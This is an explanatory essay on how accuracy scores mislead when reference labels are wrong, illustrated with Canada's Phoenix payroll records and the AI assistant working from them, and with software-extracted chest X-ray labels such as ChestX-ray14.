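# Evaluating AI accuracy when the historical records are known to be wrong

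## What an accuracy score means when the reference answers are wrong

The usual way to evaluate an AI system is to run it on past cases and count how often its output matches the answer on file. For example, a payroll assistant's pay rates are compared with the stored rates, and a medical model's X-ray readings with the stored readings. The share of matches is called accuracy, but it measures accuracy only if the stored answers are correct. Often many of them are wrong, especially where an earlier automated system produced them. Phoenix, the Canadian government's pay system, left wrong pay amounts in public servants' files, and a computer system in Michigan filed fraud findings against unemployed people who had committed no fraud. A new system that closely matches files like these may be doing the job well or repeating the old mistakes.

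Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, describes the standard procedure for systems that learn from examples. Developers train the system on one set of labelled cases, hold back a second set, and compute how often the system's predictions match the second set's labels. This procedure assumes that the labels are correct, which is often untrue in practice. Su uses "labeller" for any source of labels, including a person, a sensor, a laboratory test or another classifier.

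A record is the stored answer for a past case, right or wrong. The reference label is the answer an evaluator scores the system against, and it often comes from a record. The true answer is the one you would get by applying the rules or reading the facts correctly, whether or not anyone has written it down. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the system's output matches the reference label, and accuracy is the share in which it matches the true answer.

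Other fields make the same distinction in different terms. In learning theory, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses "risk" only for a system's true error rate and "disagreement rate" for its error rate against possibly faulty labels. In medical regulation, the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises manufacturers against using the usual accuracy terms when the comparison method is fallible, because "two tests could agree and both be wrong."

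### A worked example

Suppose an earlier system answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claimant committed fraud, in each of 1,000 past cases. It got 700 right, but nobody knows which 700. An evaluator now scores some new systems against those answers.

If 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no records are wrong, a perfect system matches only the 700 correct ones, so its agreement rate is 70%. An exact copy of the old system that produced the records scores 100%, though it is right only 70% of the time. A system that is 95% accurate, and whose errors are unrelated to which records are wrong, scores 68%.

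| System | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Share of old errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| 95% accurate, independent errors | 95% | 68% | 5% |
| Exact copy of the old system | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows the repeated-error rate, which is the share of cases the earlier system got wrong in which the new system gives the same wrong answer.

The 68% takes a short derivation. On a yes-or-no question, a system and a record match when both are right or both are wrong. Write a for the system's accuracy and r for the share of records that are right. If the two sets of errors are independent, both are right in a·r of cases and both are wrong in (1−a)(1−r) of them. So

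agreement = a·r + (1−a)(1−r)

If the new system is right 95% of the time (a = 0.95) and the reference answers are right 70% of the time (r = 0.70), the measured accuracy is 0.665 + 0.015, or 0.68. The second term is the 15 cases in every 1,000 in which the new system happens to make the same mistake as the reference and is marked correct.

Diochnos proves the same identity in terms of errors, crediting it to Angluin and Laird, and concludes that a more accurate system has a higher expected agreement rate as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong and the errors are purely random. The expected ranking of systems therefore stays the same, but the differences between their scores shrink. When 70% of the records are right, a rise in accuracy from 85% to 95% raises the expected score only from 64% to 68%, a difference that could easily be hard to detect with a small test set.

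*Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings* (Lehner, 2014) divides the second term by N−1 for questions with N possible answers, assuming that all wrong answers are equally likely. Two independent mistakes about a pay rate will rarely produce the same figure.

Independence also limits the score: when more than half the records are right, a system with independent errors can't be expected to score above r. Developers sometimes estimate this limit in advance. *TamilEOT* (2026), which introduces a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates that about 97.1% of its labels are correct, based on 197 clips and one listener. A model that scored much higher than that would be agreeing with some of the labeller's errors. The best model reached 86.13%, so label quality was not yet limiting its score.

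In the fraud example the ceiling is 70%. If a system scores 90%, solving the identity for a gives an accuracy of 150%, which is impossible. The independence assumption must therefore be false, and the new system must be making many of the old system's mistakes.

### What the score allows without independence

The score still narrows the system's true accuracy to a range. Suppose there are 1,000 records, 70% of them are right, and the new system agrees with 90% of the 1,000. If all 100 disagreements correct a wrong record, the system is right 800 times. If all 100 replace a right answer with a wrong one, it is right 600 times. Its accuracy is therefore between 60% and 80%, so it could be clearly better or clearly worse than the old system.

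For the general formula, let g be the agreement rate and x the share of cases in which the record is right and the system agrees with it. The system is right in those cases, and also where the record is wrong and the system departs from it, which is a share of 1 − r − g + x. Adding the two gives

accuracy = 1 − r − g + 2x

Only x is unknown. It can't exceed r or g, and it can't fall below r + g − 1 or below zero. These are the classical Fréchet limits on how far two events can overlap, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to the errors of two AI models. Putting in the extremes,

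|r + g − 1| ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |r − g|

The width of the range depends on the quality of the records. If 97% of them are right, an agreement rate of 90% means an accuracy between 87% and 93%, which is good enough for many purposes. If 70% are right, an agreement rate of 70% is compatible with any accuracy from 40% to 100%. (With more than two possible answers the upper limit stands, and the lower one becomes r + g − 1, or zero if that is negative. The 60% to 80% range doesn't change.)

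The repeated-error rate, m, is the number that closes the gap. On a yes-or-no question,

accuracy = g + (1 − r)(1 − 2m)

If a system agrees 90% of the time with records that are 70% right, then m, the share of the records' errors that it repeats, must be at least two-thirds. The system is 80% accurate if m is exactly two-thirds and 60% accurate if m is 100%. Comparing the system with the records can't establish m or r, the share of records that are right. Estimating either requires finding the true answer in at least some cases.

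### How the records went wrong

Whether a new system will repeat old errors depends a good deal on the kind of error. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes errors that are equally likely in every case, errors whose rate depends only on the case's true class, and errors whose rate depends on the individual case's features.

Random errors are the slips of a tired typist. They lower everyone's score and, on average, leave the order of systems alone.

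Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a system, test or judge marks positive. The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it marks positive. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive. Records can be accurate for one class and inaccurate for the other, and prevalence determines how much this distorts the score. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a perfect diagnostic model scored against labels that a language model had extracted from radiology reports. Suppose 10% of 10,000 patients are sick, and the labels mark every sick patient positive but have a false-positive rate of 10%. The labels then mark 1,000 sick patients and 900 healthy ones as positive. The perfect model marks only the 1,000 sick patients, so its measured sensitivity is about 53%.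 If 30% of the patients were sick, its measured sensitivity would be about 81% with the same label error rates.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a perfect system still ranks first under errors of this sort, provided that the correct label is still the most common one within each true class. The ranking of imperfect systems can change, however. If the records catch only 60% of true positives and never err on negatives, getting a truly positive case right instead of wrong raises a system's score, on average, by only a fifth as much as it would for a truly negative case. A system that predicts too few positives can therefore outscore a better one.

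Systematic errors recur in the same direction in the same kind of case, and they can make a flawed system score higher than a perfect one. Suppose the 300 wrong records all concern people who held two jobs at once, and the old program marked every one of them as fraud. A new system trained on the records can learn this pattern as easily as it learns a valid one. It will then match the record in every such case, while a system that applies the law correctly will match in none. A bigger test set won't help, and the FDA makes the same point about bias in general. The usual precaution of testing on held-back cases won't help either, because those records contain the same pattern. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warned that high accuracy on such a test set may only mean that a method has fitted the systematic noise very well.

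Automated systems are likely to make systematic errors because a program applies the same rule to the same inputs every time, so a fault in the rule affects every case that meets its conditions. Statistical models behave in much the same way. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) corrupted the labels of a dataset ten times by each of several methods. Uniform noise affected different cases from one run to the next, whereas errors from a language model kept affecting the same ones. Diochnos adds that labels from a previously trained model can be wrong more than half the time in some parts of the data, where a system raises its score by giving the wrong answer. People also make systematic errors, because of shared training or a misleading form, but a large staff of clerks will seldom all misread a rule in the same way.

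### Shared errors

A shared error is a case that the system and the record both get wrong in the same way. It counts as a match, so a reviewer who looks only at mismatches won't see it. Shared errors also raise the score. In the fraud example, a 95%-accurate system would make 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If all 50 fall on cases that the records also have wrong, its agreement rate is 75%. If none do, it is 65%. Two equally accurate systems can therefore score ten points apart, and the one that repeats the records' errors scores higher.

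Gorbett and colleagues show that two models' separate error rates only loosely limit how often both make the same error. Two models that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims will both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and up to 5% if they are not. In tests of 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

A model and its reference labels often share errors because they rely on the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the reference label was a human reading of the same image the model received. In cadavers, a single standard digital X-ray reveals only about 27% of the lesions that tissue examination confirms, and the dentist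 and model both miss lesions the image doesn't show. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% against people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that two specialists read blind. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the difference in labels may not explain the whole gap. Hiding the model's output from the dentist, a standard safeguard, doesn't prevent errors caused by what the image fails to show.

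Labels from a single language model raise a similar worry, which a second model can help check inexpensively. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) used the same language model to label its training and test data, then ran a model from another family on all 1,065 test items. The second model gave the same answer on 96.5% of them. This is some reassurance, though the two models could still share errors.

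Wrong reference labels can raise or lower an accuracy score. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, finds that the effect depends on prevalence and on the kind of error. Broadly, a good system looks worse than it is when the reference errors are independent of its own, and better when the two are strongly correlated. When a new test agrees poorly with a fallible standard, the FDA says there is "no statistical solution" to determining which one is wrong.

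Knowing the reference's own error rate from another source helps in estimating true accuracy. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, reanalysed a widely used rapid COVID-19 test. In its makers' comparison with the laboratory PCR test, the rapid test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. If PCR itself misses 10% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test actually misses between 20% and 23.9%, regardless of how the two tests' errors are related.

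### Where better answers come from

When rules determine the answer, as with pay, an evaluator can recompute it from the original inputs, provided those are right. Later events settle other cases, as when a disease becomes apparent, and the FDA accepts clinical follow-up as part of a reference standard. But the later event must answer the original question. Two of the dental studies labelled X-rays by how treatment had turned out three and nine years later, which tests a forecast but gives little evidence of whether a lesion was there when the X-ray was taken. Appeals produce a second decision on the evidence, but only for people who appealed, who are unlikely to be typical. The remaining source is adjudication, in which qualified people judge a case afresh from its evidence under a written standard. The FDA wants an expert panel's criteria settled independently of the new test's results,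 ideally before anyone collects a specimen, since a standard shaped by the test's own output will favour the test. Adjudicators can also be wrong. Lehner points out that raters can agree closely because they all made the same mistake, and that on hard problems the system may be more accurate than the experts who judge it.

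## Canada's pay records and the AI assistant that works from them

Since 2016 the Canadian government has paid its employees through Phoenix, a central payroll system. From the start, Phoenix underpaid some of them, overpaid others and left some with no pay at all. It still handles about $38 billion a year for more than 430,000 current and former public servants. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that runs federal pay, now uses an AI assistant to help clear the backlog of pay cases. The assistant takes the facts of each case from Phoenix.

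Many of the facts in the pay records are wrong or out of date, which makes it difficult to check an AI system that uses them. Pay should otherwise be one of the easier areas to check, because an evaluator can recompute the right amount from written rules.

### How errors got into the records

When Phoenix replaced a 40-year-old system, the government also reorganised its pay staff. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026), 46 departments and agencies transferred their pay work to a new Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The government eliminated about 1,200 pay advisor positions and created 550 positions at the centre, 460 of them for advisors. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Lessons Learned and Applied to HR and Pay Transformation* (2026) recounts a 2018 review by the consultants Goss Gilroy, who concluded that the project's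 managers had underestimated its complexity, cut capacity too early and launched before the technology or the organisation was ready. By January 2018, the Pay Centre had 633,000 transactions waiting, 384,000 of them with financial consequences, according to the Government of Canada's *Pay system* (2020).

When an employee's pay needs to change, the employee or a manager sends the Pay Centre a form with supporting documents. The employee's department enters the change in its human resources (HR) system, which sends the data to Phoenix. An advisor at the Pay Centre processes the request and enters more data. Phoenix then calculates the pay, and the department reviews and authorises it. A data entry mistake by either the department or the Pay Centre means Phoenix calculates from wrong data.

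About 30 HR systems feed Phoenix. Arianne Reza, deputy minister of Public Services and Procurement Canada, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts on 6 May 2026 that these systems store dates in different formats, and that inconsistent start dates had caused many of Phoenix's problems (*Evidence*, 2026). In the department's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), Alex Benay, the associate deputy minister then in charge of pay, said that departments had also used 66 different letters of offer, some with the month before the day and some with the year first. He added that nobody had cleaned the old data before the move to Phoenix, and that the data moved across were faulty.

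Phoenix's calculations are no longer the main cause of pay errors. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, has audited Phoenix since 2016, and she told the committee that the causes have changed over that time. Each year her office checks the pay of a sample of employees. In its *Commentary on the 2024–2025 Financial Audits* (2025), the office attributed about two thirds of the errors it found to data entry, about one third to delays in processing pay changes, and none to Phoenix's calculations.

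### The backlog and the move to Dayforce

The government is replacing Phoenix and the HR systems with Dayforce, a commercial product for both pay and HR, at an estimated cost of more than $4.2 billion. In the March 2026 audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada reported that the Pay Centre had a backlog of 233,653 transactions on 30 September 2025, affecting 133,619 employees. A transaction joins the backlog when the centre misses its processing deadline. Two thirds of the backlog was more than a year old, and Hogan told the committee that about 16,000 cases were at least six years old.

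Most of these transactions are requests to change or correct someone's pay. Until an advisor deals with the request, Phoenix keeps paying that person based on information already reported as out of date. In March 2026, though, the department classed 65,000 of the 206,000 waiting transactions as general inquiries or as having no financial impact.

The department and the auditors count the backlog differently. The department's dashboard for 24 September 2025 showed 186,000 transactions past their deadline, about 48,000 fewer than the auditors found six days later. The auditors included transactions and time that the department leaves out, such as the time it spends waiting for another organisation to send documents.

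The auditors warned that if the department doesn't clear the backlog before the move, existing errors could carry over into Dayforce. The risk grew in January 2026, when the department shortened the schedule by three years. Every organisation is now due to move by 31 March 2031. Reza told the committee that the goal is to enter Dayforce with no backlog.

That goal is sensible, but it makes it more important to close each case correctly along the way. An open request shows that the record is in doubt. Once an advisor closes it, with or without an AI system's help, the result moves to Dayforce as a settled fact. A mistake made at this stage would be harder to find than the one it replaced, and it could spread further if later AI agents use past decisions to guide new ones.

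### What the assistant does

In May 2024, Public Services and Procurement Canada (2024) said it was interested in AI for pay because a system could answer officers' questions and do calculations from the collective agreements, the government's contracts with its unions. The fullest account of the system it built is an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire that the Canadian government uses for automated decision systems. According to the Open Government Portal, the department first released the assessment in April 2024 and revised the entry in March 2025.

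Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* explains that the assistant at first handled only acting pay cases more than 365 days old. Acting pay is what an employee receives for temporarily filling a higher-level job. For each case, software pulls the relevant data from Phoenix, and the department plans to add data from the Pay Centre's case management tool. The assistant compares the data with collective agreements, directives, job aids and approved procedures. It then writes a summary for the advisor, with a recommendation and the steps that led to it. In one example from the assessment, if the salary on file for an AS-03 job differs from the one in the collective agreement, the assistant points this out and gives both figures.

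The advisor then makes a separate assessment and decides whether to accept, amend or override the assistant's recommendations. The assistant never takes action itself.

The department reported that the assistant had cut "touch time", the time an advisor spends handling a case, by an average of 22% for acting cases in the backlog. This figure measures only speed, and its origin is a little unclear. An earlier version of Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gives the same 22%, although the assistant was then running on synthetic data, meaning artificial cases. The later version describes real data from Phoenix but repeats the figure, so the 22% may be a poor guide to the time saved on real cases.

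The department answered that it would have a documented process to manage the risk of outdated or unreliable data, but that it would not make the process public. It gave the same answers about documenting how it fixed data problems during design. Outsiders therefore can't judge the safeguard that matters most for a tool reading Phoenix data, though it may be a good one.

The department also reported that it had neither set up nor planned a recourse process for people who want to challenge a decision. Public servants can still ask the Pay Centre to fix an error, but that request joins the same queue. In the assessment, the department describes the effects of a decision as probably reversible and "most likely to be brief", because an advisor can amend a wrong transaction. But the auditors found that 21% of employees in their 2024–25 sample still needed a correction at the end of the year, up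 from 14% a year earlier. They also found that nearly half of the $472 million in overpayments that the centre was trying to recover had been outstanding for more than five years.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 iNFOnews reported that 30 advisors using the assistant had processed more than 4,300 backlog transactions over a few months of testing. The department then set a larger target of using AI and automation on 160,000 cases between April 2025 and June 2026. By late September 2025 it had reached 6% of that target. At the October session, Benay blamed a slow start. He said five types of work had since gone live, among them membership fees, which would cover about 50,000 cases a year. Four more types due by the end of December would bring the total to about 135,000.

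In the four weeks to 25 March 2026, the centre processed 104,000 transactions, 25,000 of them through automation of all kinds, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's briefing for the May hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). The department doesn't say how many of the 25,000 involved the assistant.

All of these figures count cases, and none measures how many cases ended with the right pay. At the October session, an employee asserted that processing errors were growing because advisors were putting productivity ahead of quality, and asked how the department would stop this. Benay replied that the question confused him because the numbers were improving, and he cited the shrinking queue. But the queue shrinks whether or not advisors close cases correctly. Another participant complained that advisors often closed cases without fixing anything. Anonymous remarks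 are weak evidence of a problem, but answering them would require a measure of accuracy.

None of these documents contains an accuracy figure for the assistant, though the department may have published one elsewhere or since. The peer review might contain one. Because of the assistant's impact score, the department must either consult an outside expert and publish the review or a plain summary of it, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The auditors read documents on the Pay Centre's use of AI for their 2026 report, but they reported no test of the assistant.

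### Why recomputing pay helps, and where it fails

The department chose to have the assistant work from rules, so it takes the facts of a case, looks up the rule and works out the amount. An AI system could instead learn from past payments what employees in a given situation usually receive, but it would also learn Phoenix's mistakes. Working from rules is the better choice when the records are full of errors, because an old wrong payment doesn't affect the new one.

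Recomputing gives the right answer if the system applies the rules correctly to correct facts. For acting pay, the main facts are the employee's classification (job level) and step (position on that level's pay scale), the classification of the job being filled, and the start and end dates.

This example uses an invented rule and invented pay rates. An employee earns $3,000 every two weeks. She fills a higher-level job from Monday 12 February to Friday 27 December 2024, which is 23 two-week pay periods. The agreement puts her at step 1 of the higher level, which pays $3,300, so she is owed an extra $300 per period, or $6,900 in all. The table shows what happens under four mistakes.

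| Mistake | Extra pay Phoenix issued | Extra pay recomputed from Phoenix's facts | Correct extra pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts on file are right, but no advisor processed the request | $0 | $6,900 | $6,900 |
| An advisor typed the new rate as $3,030 | $690 | $6,900 | $6,900 |
| The file has a start date of 2 December | $600 | $600 | $6,900 |
| The file has step 2 ($3,420) instead of step 1 | $9,660 | $9,660 | $6,900 |

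The wrong start date is the kind of error that mixed date formats produce. Someone wrote 12/02/2024, meaning 12 February, and a system that puts the month first read it as 2 December.

Recomputing fixes the unprocessed request and the mistyped rate, but it repeats the wrong date and the wrong step, leaving the employee $6,300 short in one case and $2,760 overpaid in the other. If an evaluator scored the assistant by how often it matched the extra pay that Phoenix issued, the assistant would lose marks on the two cases it got right and gain marks on the two it got wrong.

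Checking the salary on file against the collective agreement, as in the AS-03 example, would catch the mistyped rate. It would miss the wrong step, because the agreement lists $3,420 as the salary for step 2. The assistant's other reference documents wouldn't catch that error either, since only the employee's own paperwork can show which step she was on or when she started.

The auditors' breakdown doesn't show how often recomputing would fail in practice, because "data entry" could cover both a mistyped rate and a wrong date. Errors caused by delay are easier to fix once the facts arrive. Until then, recomputing from Phoenix returns the employee's ordinary pay.

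An advisor who opened the signed letter would notice the wrong date. But the department built the assistant because advisors had complained about the time they spent looking things up. Much of that time goes on finding rules, which software can safely take over, but some presumably goes on reading the employee's own documents. An advisor whose summary shows no discrepancy has less reason to open them. The department expects advisors to assess each case themselves, but it would have to measure whether they do so thoroughly with a target of 160,000 cases to meet.

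### Is federal pay 98.4% accurate, or wrong for 29% of employees?

The department publishes an accuracy figure for federal pay as a whole, and reported an average of 98.4% at the end of 2025. Reza gave 98.6% at the May 2026 hearing. The auditors found that 29% of the employees in their sample had an error in their basic or acting pay during 2024–25, down from 32% the year before.

The auditors' 29% is the share of employees who had at least one wrong payment during the year, so one error in 26 payments is enough for an employee to be counted. The department's briefing gives no method for the 98.4%, but Reza discussed it alongside the 12 million paycheques the government issues each year, so it is probably a share of payments.

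If each of an employee's 26 payments a year has a 98.4% chance of being right, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.984²⁶ ≈ 0.34

So about 34% of employees would have an error in a given year, slightly more than the auditors found. At 98.6%, the share would be 31%. Both figures could therefore be true.

Independence is a poor assumption because an unprocessed acting request makes every payment wrong until somebody deals with it. The average employee receives 26 × 0.016, or about 0.42, wrong payments a year. Without assuming independence, 98.4% accuracy could mean that anywhere from 1.6% of employees are affected, if the same people get the wrong pay every time, to about 42%, if nobody has more than one wrong payment. If the errors fall on 29% of employees, each of them has about 1.4 wrong payments a year. If a typical error lasted for four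 payments, only about 10% of employees would have one.

The two figures are compatible only if most errors last for one or two payments. If errors usually last longer, the department must be missing some of what the auditors count. The auditors found that 21% of sampled employees still needed a correction at year-end, which is some evidence that errors last longer. It is not conclusive, because a single wrong payment can take a long time to correct. The two figures also cover different periods, as the auditors' year ended in March 2025.

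The definition of "accurate" could matter even more. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Supporting Documentation* defines accuracy, for a separate published indicator, as the accuracy of the gross-to-net calculation, which subtracts deductions from gross pay. By that definition, an employee who spent a year acting in a higher job at her old salary was paid accurately if the deductions were right. Nothing shows that the 98.4% figure uses this definition. The department blames most of the remaining errors on late or incorrect HR entries, which suggests that it counts at least some wrong gross amounts as errors.

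Neither figure shows that the assistant is accurate. Most of the 12 million payments presumably repeat the previous one, but the assistant works on cases where something has changed. If 5% of payments involved a change and all the others were right, an overall accuracy of 98.4% would mean that only 68% of the payments involving a change were right.

### The department's case

The department's strongest argument is that waiting also does harm. It wrote in the assessment that manual work couldn't keep pace with new cases, and the auditors agree that delay makes a case more complex and slower to process correctly. Someone who has waited six years for acting pay is much better off with an answer that is probably right than with no answer.

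The department also argues that its safeguards limit the damage from a wrong recommendation. The assistant shows its steps, the advisor decides, and the usual verification of transactions still applies. These safeguards protect against a misapplied rule, which an advisor who knows pay can spot from the summary, but they work less well against a wrong date that looks normal.

Officials want to fix the bad data at its source. Benay told public servants in October 2025 that no system would fix bad practices, and that a manager's late entry is an HR failure that shouldn't count against the pay system. The department has introduced seven measures to improve the data that departments submit, is moving them onto fewer HR systems, and now requires new employees to start on a Thursday so that pay periods line up. The auditors found that errors come from data entry and delay, which supports this approach.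 But it will mostly help with future cases. The assistant's first job was to work through cases more than a year old, and most of the facts in those cases were entered before these changes.

In its briefing for the May hearing, the department predicted that AI would help it process transactions "faster, with greater efficiency and accuracy". It has published evidence of greater speed, but the accuracy still needs to be tested.

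### What a sound test would need

A test could start with a random sample of cases the assistant has handled, including cases nobody has complained about. For each case, two experienced advisors would work out the correct pay from the original paperwork: the signed acting agreement, the manager's confirmation of the dates, and the collective agreement in force at the time. They would do this without seeing the assistant's recommendation, the amount in Phoenix or each other's answer. They would need to use the paperwork because advisors who took the dates from Phoenix would repeat its errors and then mark the assistant correct for making the same errors.

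The evaluators would then score the assistant's recommendation and the advisor's final decision separately. The department has said that it will log every recommendation, every override and the version of the system used, so most of the data they need should already exist. The override log wouldn't be enough by itself, because it would leave out cases where an advisor accepted a wrong recommendation.

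The most informative result would be the repeated-error rate, the share of Phoenix's wrong facts that the assistant carried into its recommendations. The assistant could be 95% accurate overall and still repeat nearly every wrong fact if only one case in twenty had one. The results should also show the size of the errors in dollars and whether they were overpayments or underpayments. Each type of work needs its own figure because membership fees are probably simpler than acting pay, and a combined score would rise as the department added easy cases.

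A comparison group would make the 22% meaningful. The centre could randomly assign similar cases to advisors with and without the assistant, then report both the time saved and the change in accuracy. If advisors were equally accurate either way, the time saved would be a clear gain.

The same question arises on a larger scale with Dayforce. The department planned to start running parallel payrolls in mid-2026. Kim Steele, an assistant deputy minister, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that it would calculate pay for more than 400,000 employees in both systems and compare the results, which she said would give a high level of assurance that the pay was right. The comparison is a good test of whether Dayforce applies the rules as Phoenix does, and the auditors now trust Phoenix's arithmetic. But it only measures how often the two systems agree. If both have the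 wrong start date of 2 December, both will pay $600 and the results will match. If someone has corrected the date in Dayforce alone, the right payment will appear as a discrepancy.

The auditors' yearly sample turns up data-entry errors that two systems sharing the same data would both repeat. Drawing some of that sample from employees whose cases the assistant has handled would be a fairly cheap way to get the missing figure for the assistant's accuracy from people who don't run the system.

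## Chest X-ray labels extracted by software

An evaluator can recompute the right pay from the original paperwork and the written rules, but no rule determines what a chest X-ray shows. A hospital usually has only a radiologist's dictated report, while an image model needs a yes-or-no label for each disease. In 2017 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) produced those labels by running software over the reports. They and other teams then used the labels both to train image models and to score them.

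### How the software read the reports

*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) presented 108,948 X-rays from 32,717 patients, with labels for eight findings such as pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs). Two text-processing programs searched each radiology report for disease names. Radiologists often name a disease only to rule it out, so the team wrote grammatical rules to remove negated and uncertain mentions. One rule applied "clear of" to every item in phrases like "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", where a simpler search might apply it only to the first. If no disease was left, the software labelled the X-ray normal.

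The team had no correct labels for its own images, so it tested the software on 2,435 reports from another collection that people had already annotated. Precision, the share of the software's positive labels that were right, was 90% overall, 93% for effusion and 66% for pneumonia. The software found only 40% of masses. The annotators also worked from the reports, so these figures don't show whether a label fits the image.

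The labels also depended heavily on the version of the software. The team soon expanded the collection to 14 findings and renamed it ChestX-ray14. The new collection had 3,172 more images, but the number labelled with atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) rose by 5,746, to 11,535. So at least 2,500 of the older images must have gained the label in the update, and each of them was mislabelled either before or after it.

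For their benchmark, Wang and colleagues randomly set aside about 20% of the collection for testing. The same software labeled the test and training images, so a model that learned the software's mistakes would score higher by repeating them.

### Checking the labels against the images

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner reviewed 50 X-rays for each of the 14 labels and recorded how often he could see the finding. Precision was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the NIH documentation had reported. With one reader and so few images, each estimate could easily be off by more than ten points. He also didn't have the patients' histories, so a few of the "wrong" labels may have been right for reasons the image didn't show.

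Two of the problems he found are systematic errors that a held-back test set can't reveal. Many of the images labelled emphysema, a lung disease, came from patients with subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, because the software matched the word without distinguishing the two conditions. Many of the images labelled pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Even when those labels are correct, a model can score well by detecting the drain, which doesn't help the patients who most need a detector, those without a drain.

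Similar software also made simpler mistakes. One labelling program marked a patient as having pneumonia although the patient's report concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*).

Later teams trained on extracted labels but had radiologists read the test images. Stanford researchers trained CheXNet, a pneumonia detector, on the NIH collection and tested it on 420 of the collection's images that four radiologists had re-read. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) used software to extract labels for 224,316 Stanford X-rays, then tested models on 500 studies, using the consensus of five radiologists as the reference label. The best model did better than three other radiologists on three of the five findings compared.

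### What happens to scores when the reference changes

In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) collected labels from both the X-rays and the reports of 650 patients at Cambridge University Hospitals, so the two kinds of label can be compared directly. Two consultant radiologists labelled the X-rays without seeing the reports or histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without seeing the images.

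Across 12 conditions, the radiologists marked 794 findings as present in the images, and 469 of those (59%) were negative in the reports. Of the 618 findings present in the reports, 245 (40%) were negative in the images. At most 325 findings were therefore positive in both, so a model that reproduced the radiologists' image labels exactly would have a measured sensitivity of at most 53% against the reports.

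The report has an advantage as a reference, though, because the radiologist who wrote it knew why the patient had come in and could use that to decide whether a pale patch was an infection or something else. A radiologist with only the image may have to settle for a vague label. That helps explain why 63% of the reports' positive labels for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) weren't positive in the image labels. For atelectasis, however, the reports didn't confirm 75% of the cases the panel saw. Reports can leave out findings the radiologist thinks are unimportant.

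Fytas and colleagues then scored a range of existing models against both references using the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For consolidation, the average AUC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels.

The rankings also changed, which matters more to someone choosing a model. A rank correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order under both references, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. For effusion, the correlation was about 0.96. For atelectasis, it was 0.80 to 0.87 across all the models, but only about 0.21 among the vision-language models that the team had tuned on local data, which included several of the best performers. Some of the difference in ranking is probably chance, since small differences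 between similar models are hard to measure on 650 patients. Still, the top model in that group by one reference could easily be mediocre by the other.

### Why rare findings suffer most

Suppose 2% of patients are ill, and the software labels all of them correctly but also labels 2% of healthy patients as ill. Out of 10,000 patients, it labels 396 as ill, of whom 200 are ill and 196 are healthy. A perfect reader would identify only the 200, so its sensitivity measured against the labels would be about 50% (200 of 396).

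The same 2% error does far less harm when the disease is common.

| Truly ill | Ill patients in 10,000 | Healthy patients labelled ill | Perfect reader's measured sensitivity | Perfect reader's measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 34% | 0.67 |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | 51% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 85% | 0.92 |

If p is the prevalence and f is the labels' false-positive rate, and the labels miss nobody,

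measured sensitivity of a perfect reader = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

A perfect reader would agree with a positive label only when the label is correct, so its sensitivity measured against the labels could be no higher than the label precision that Oakden-Rayner found for those images.

Evaluators often prefer the AUC because a change in prevalence alone doesn't move it, but this holds only when the labels are right. At 2% prevalence, half the cases labeled positive are healthy people. A perfect reader scores the cases that are truly positive above every negative case, but scores the mislabeled people above a negative case only 50% of the time, so its measured AUC is 0.75.

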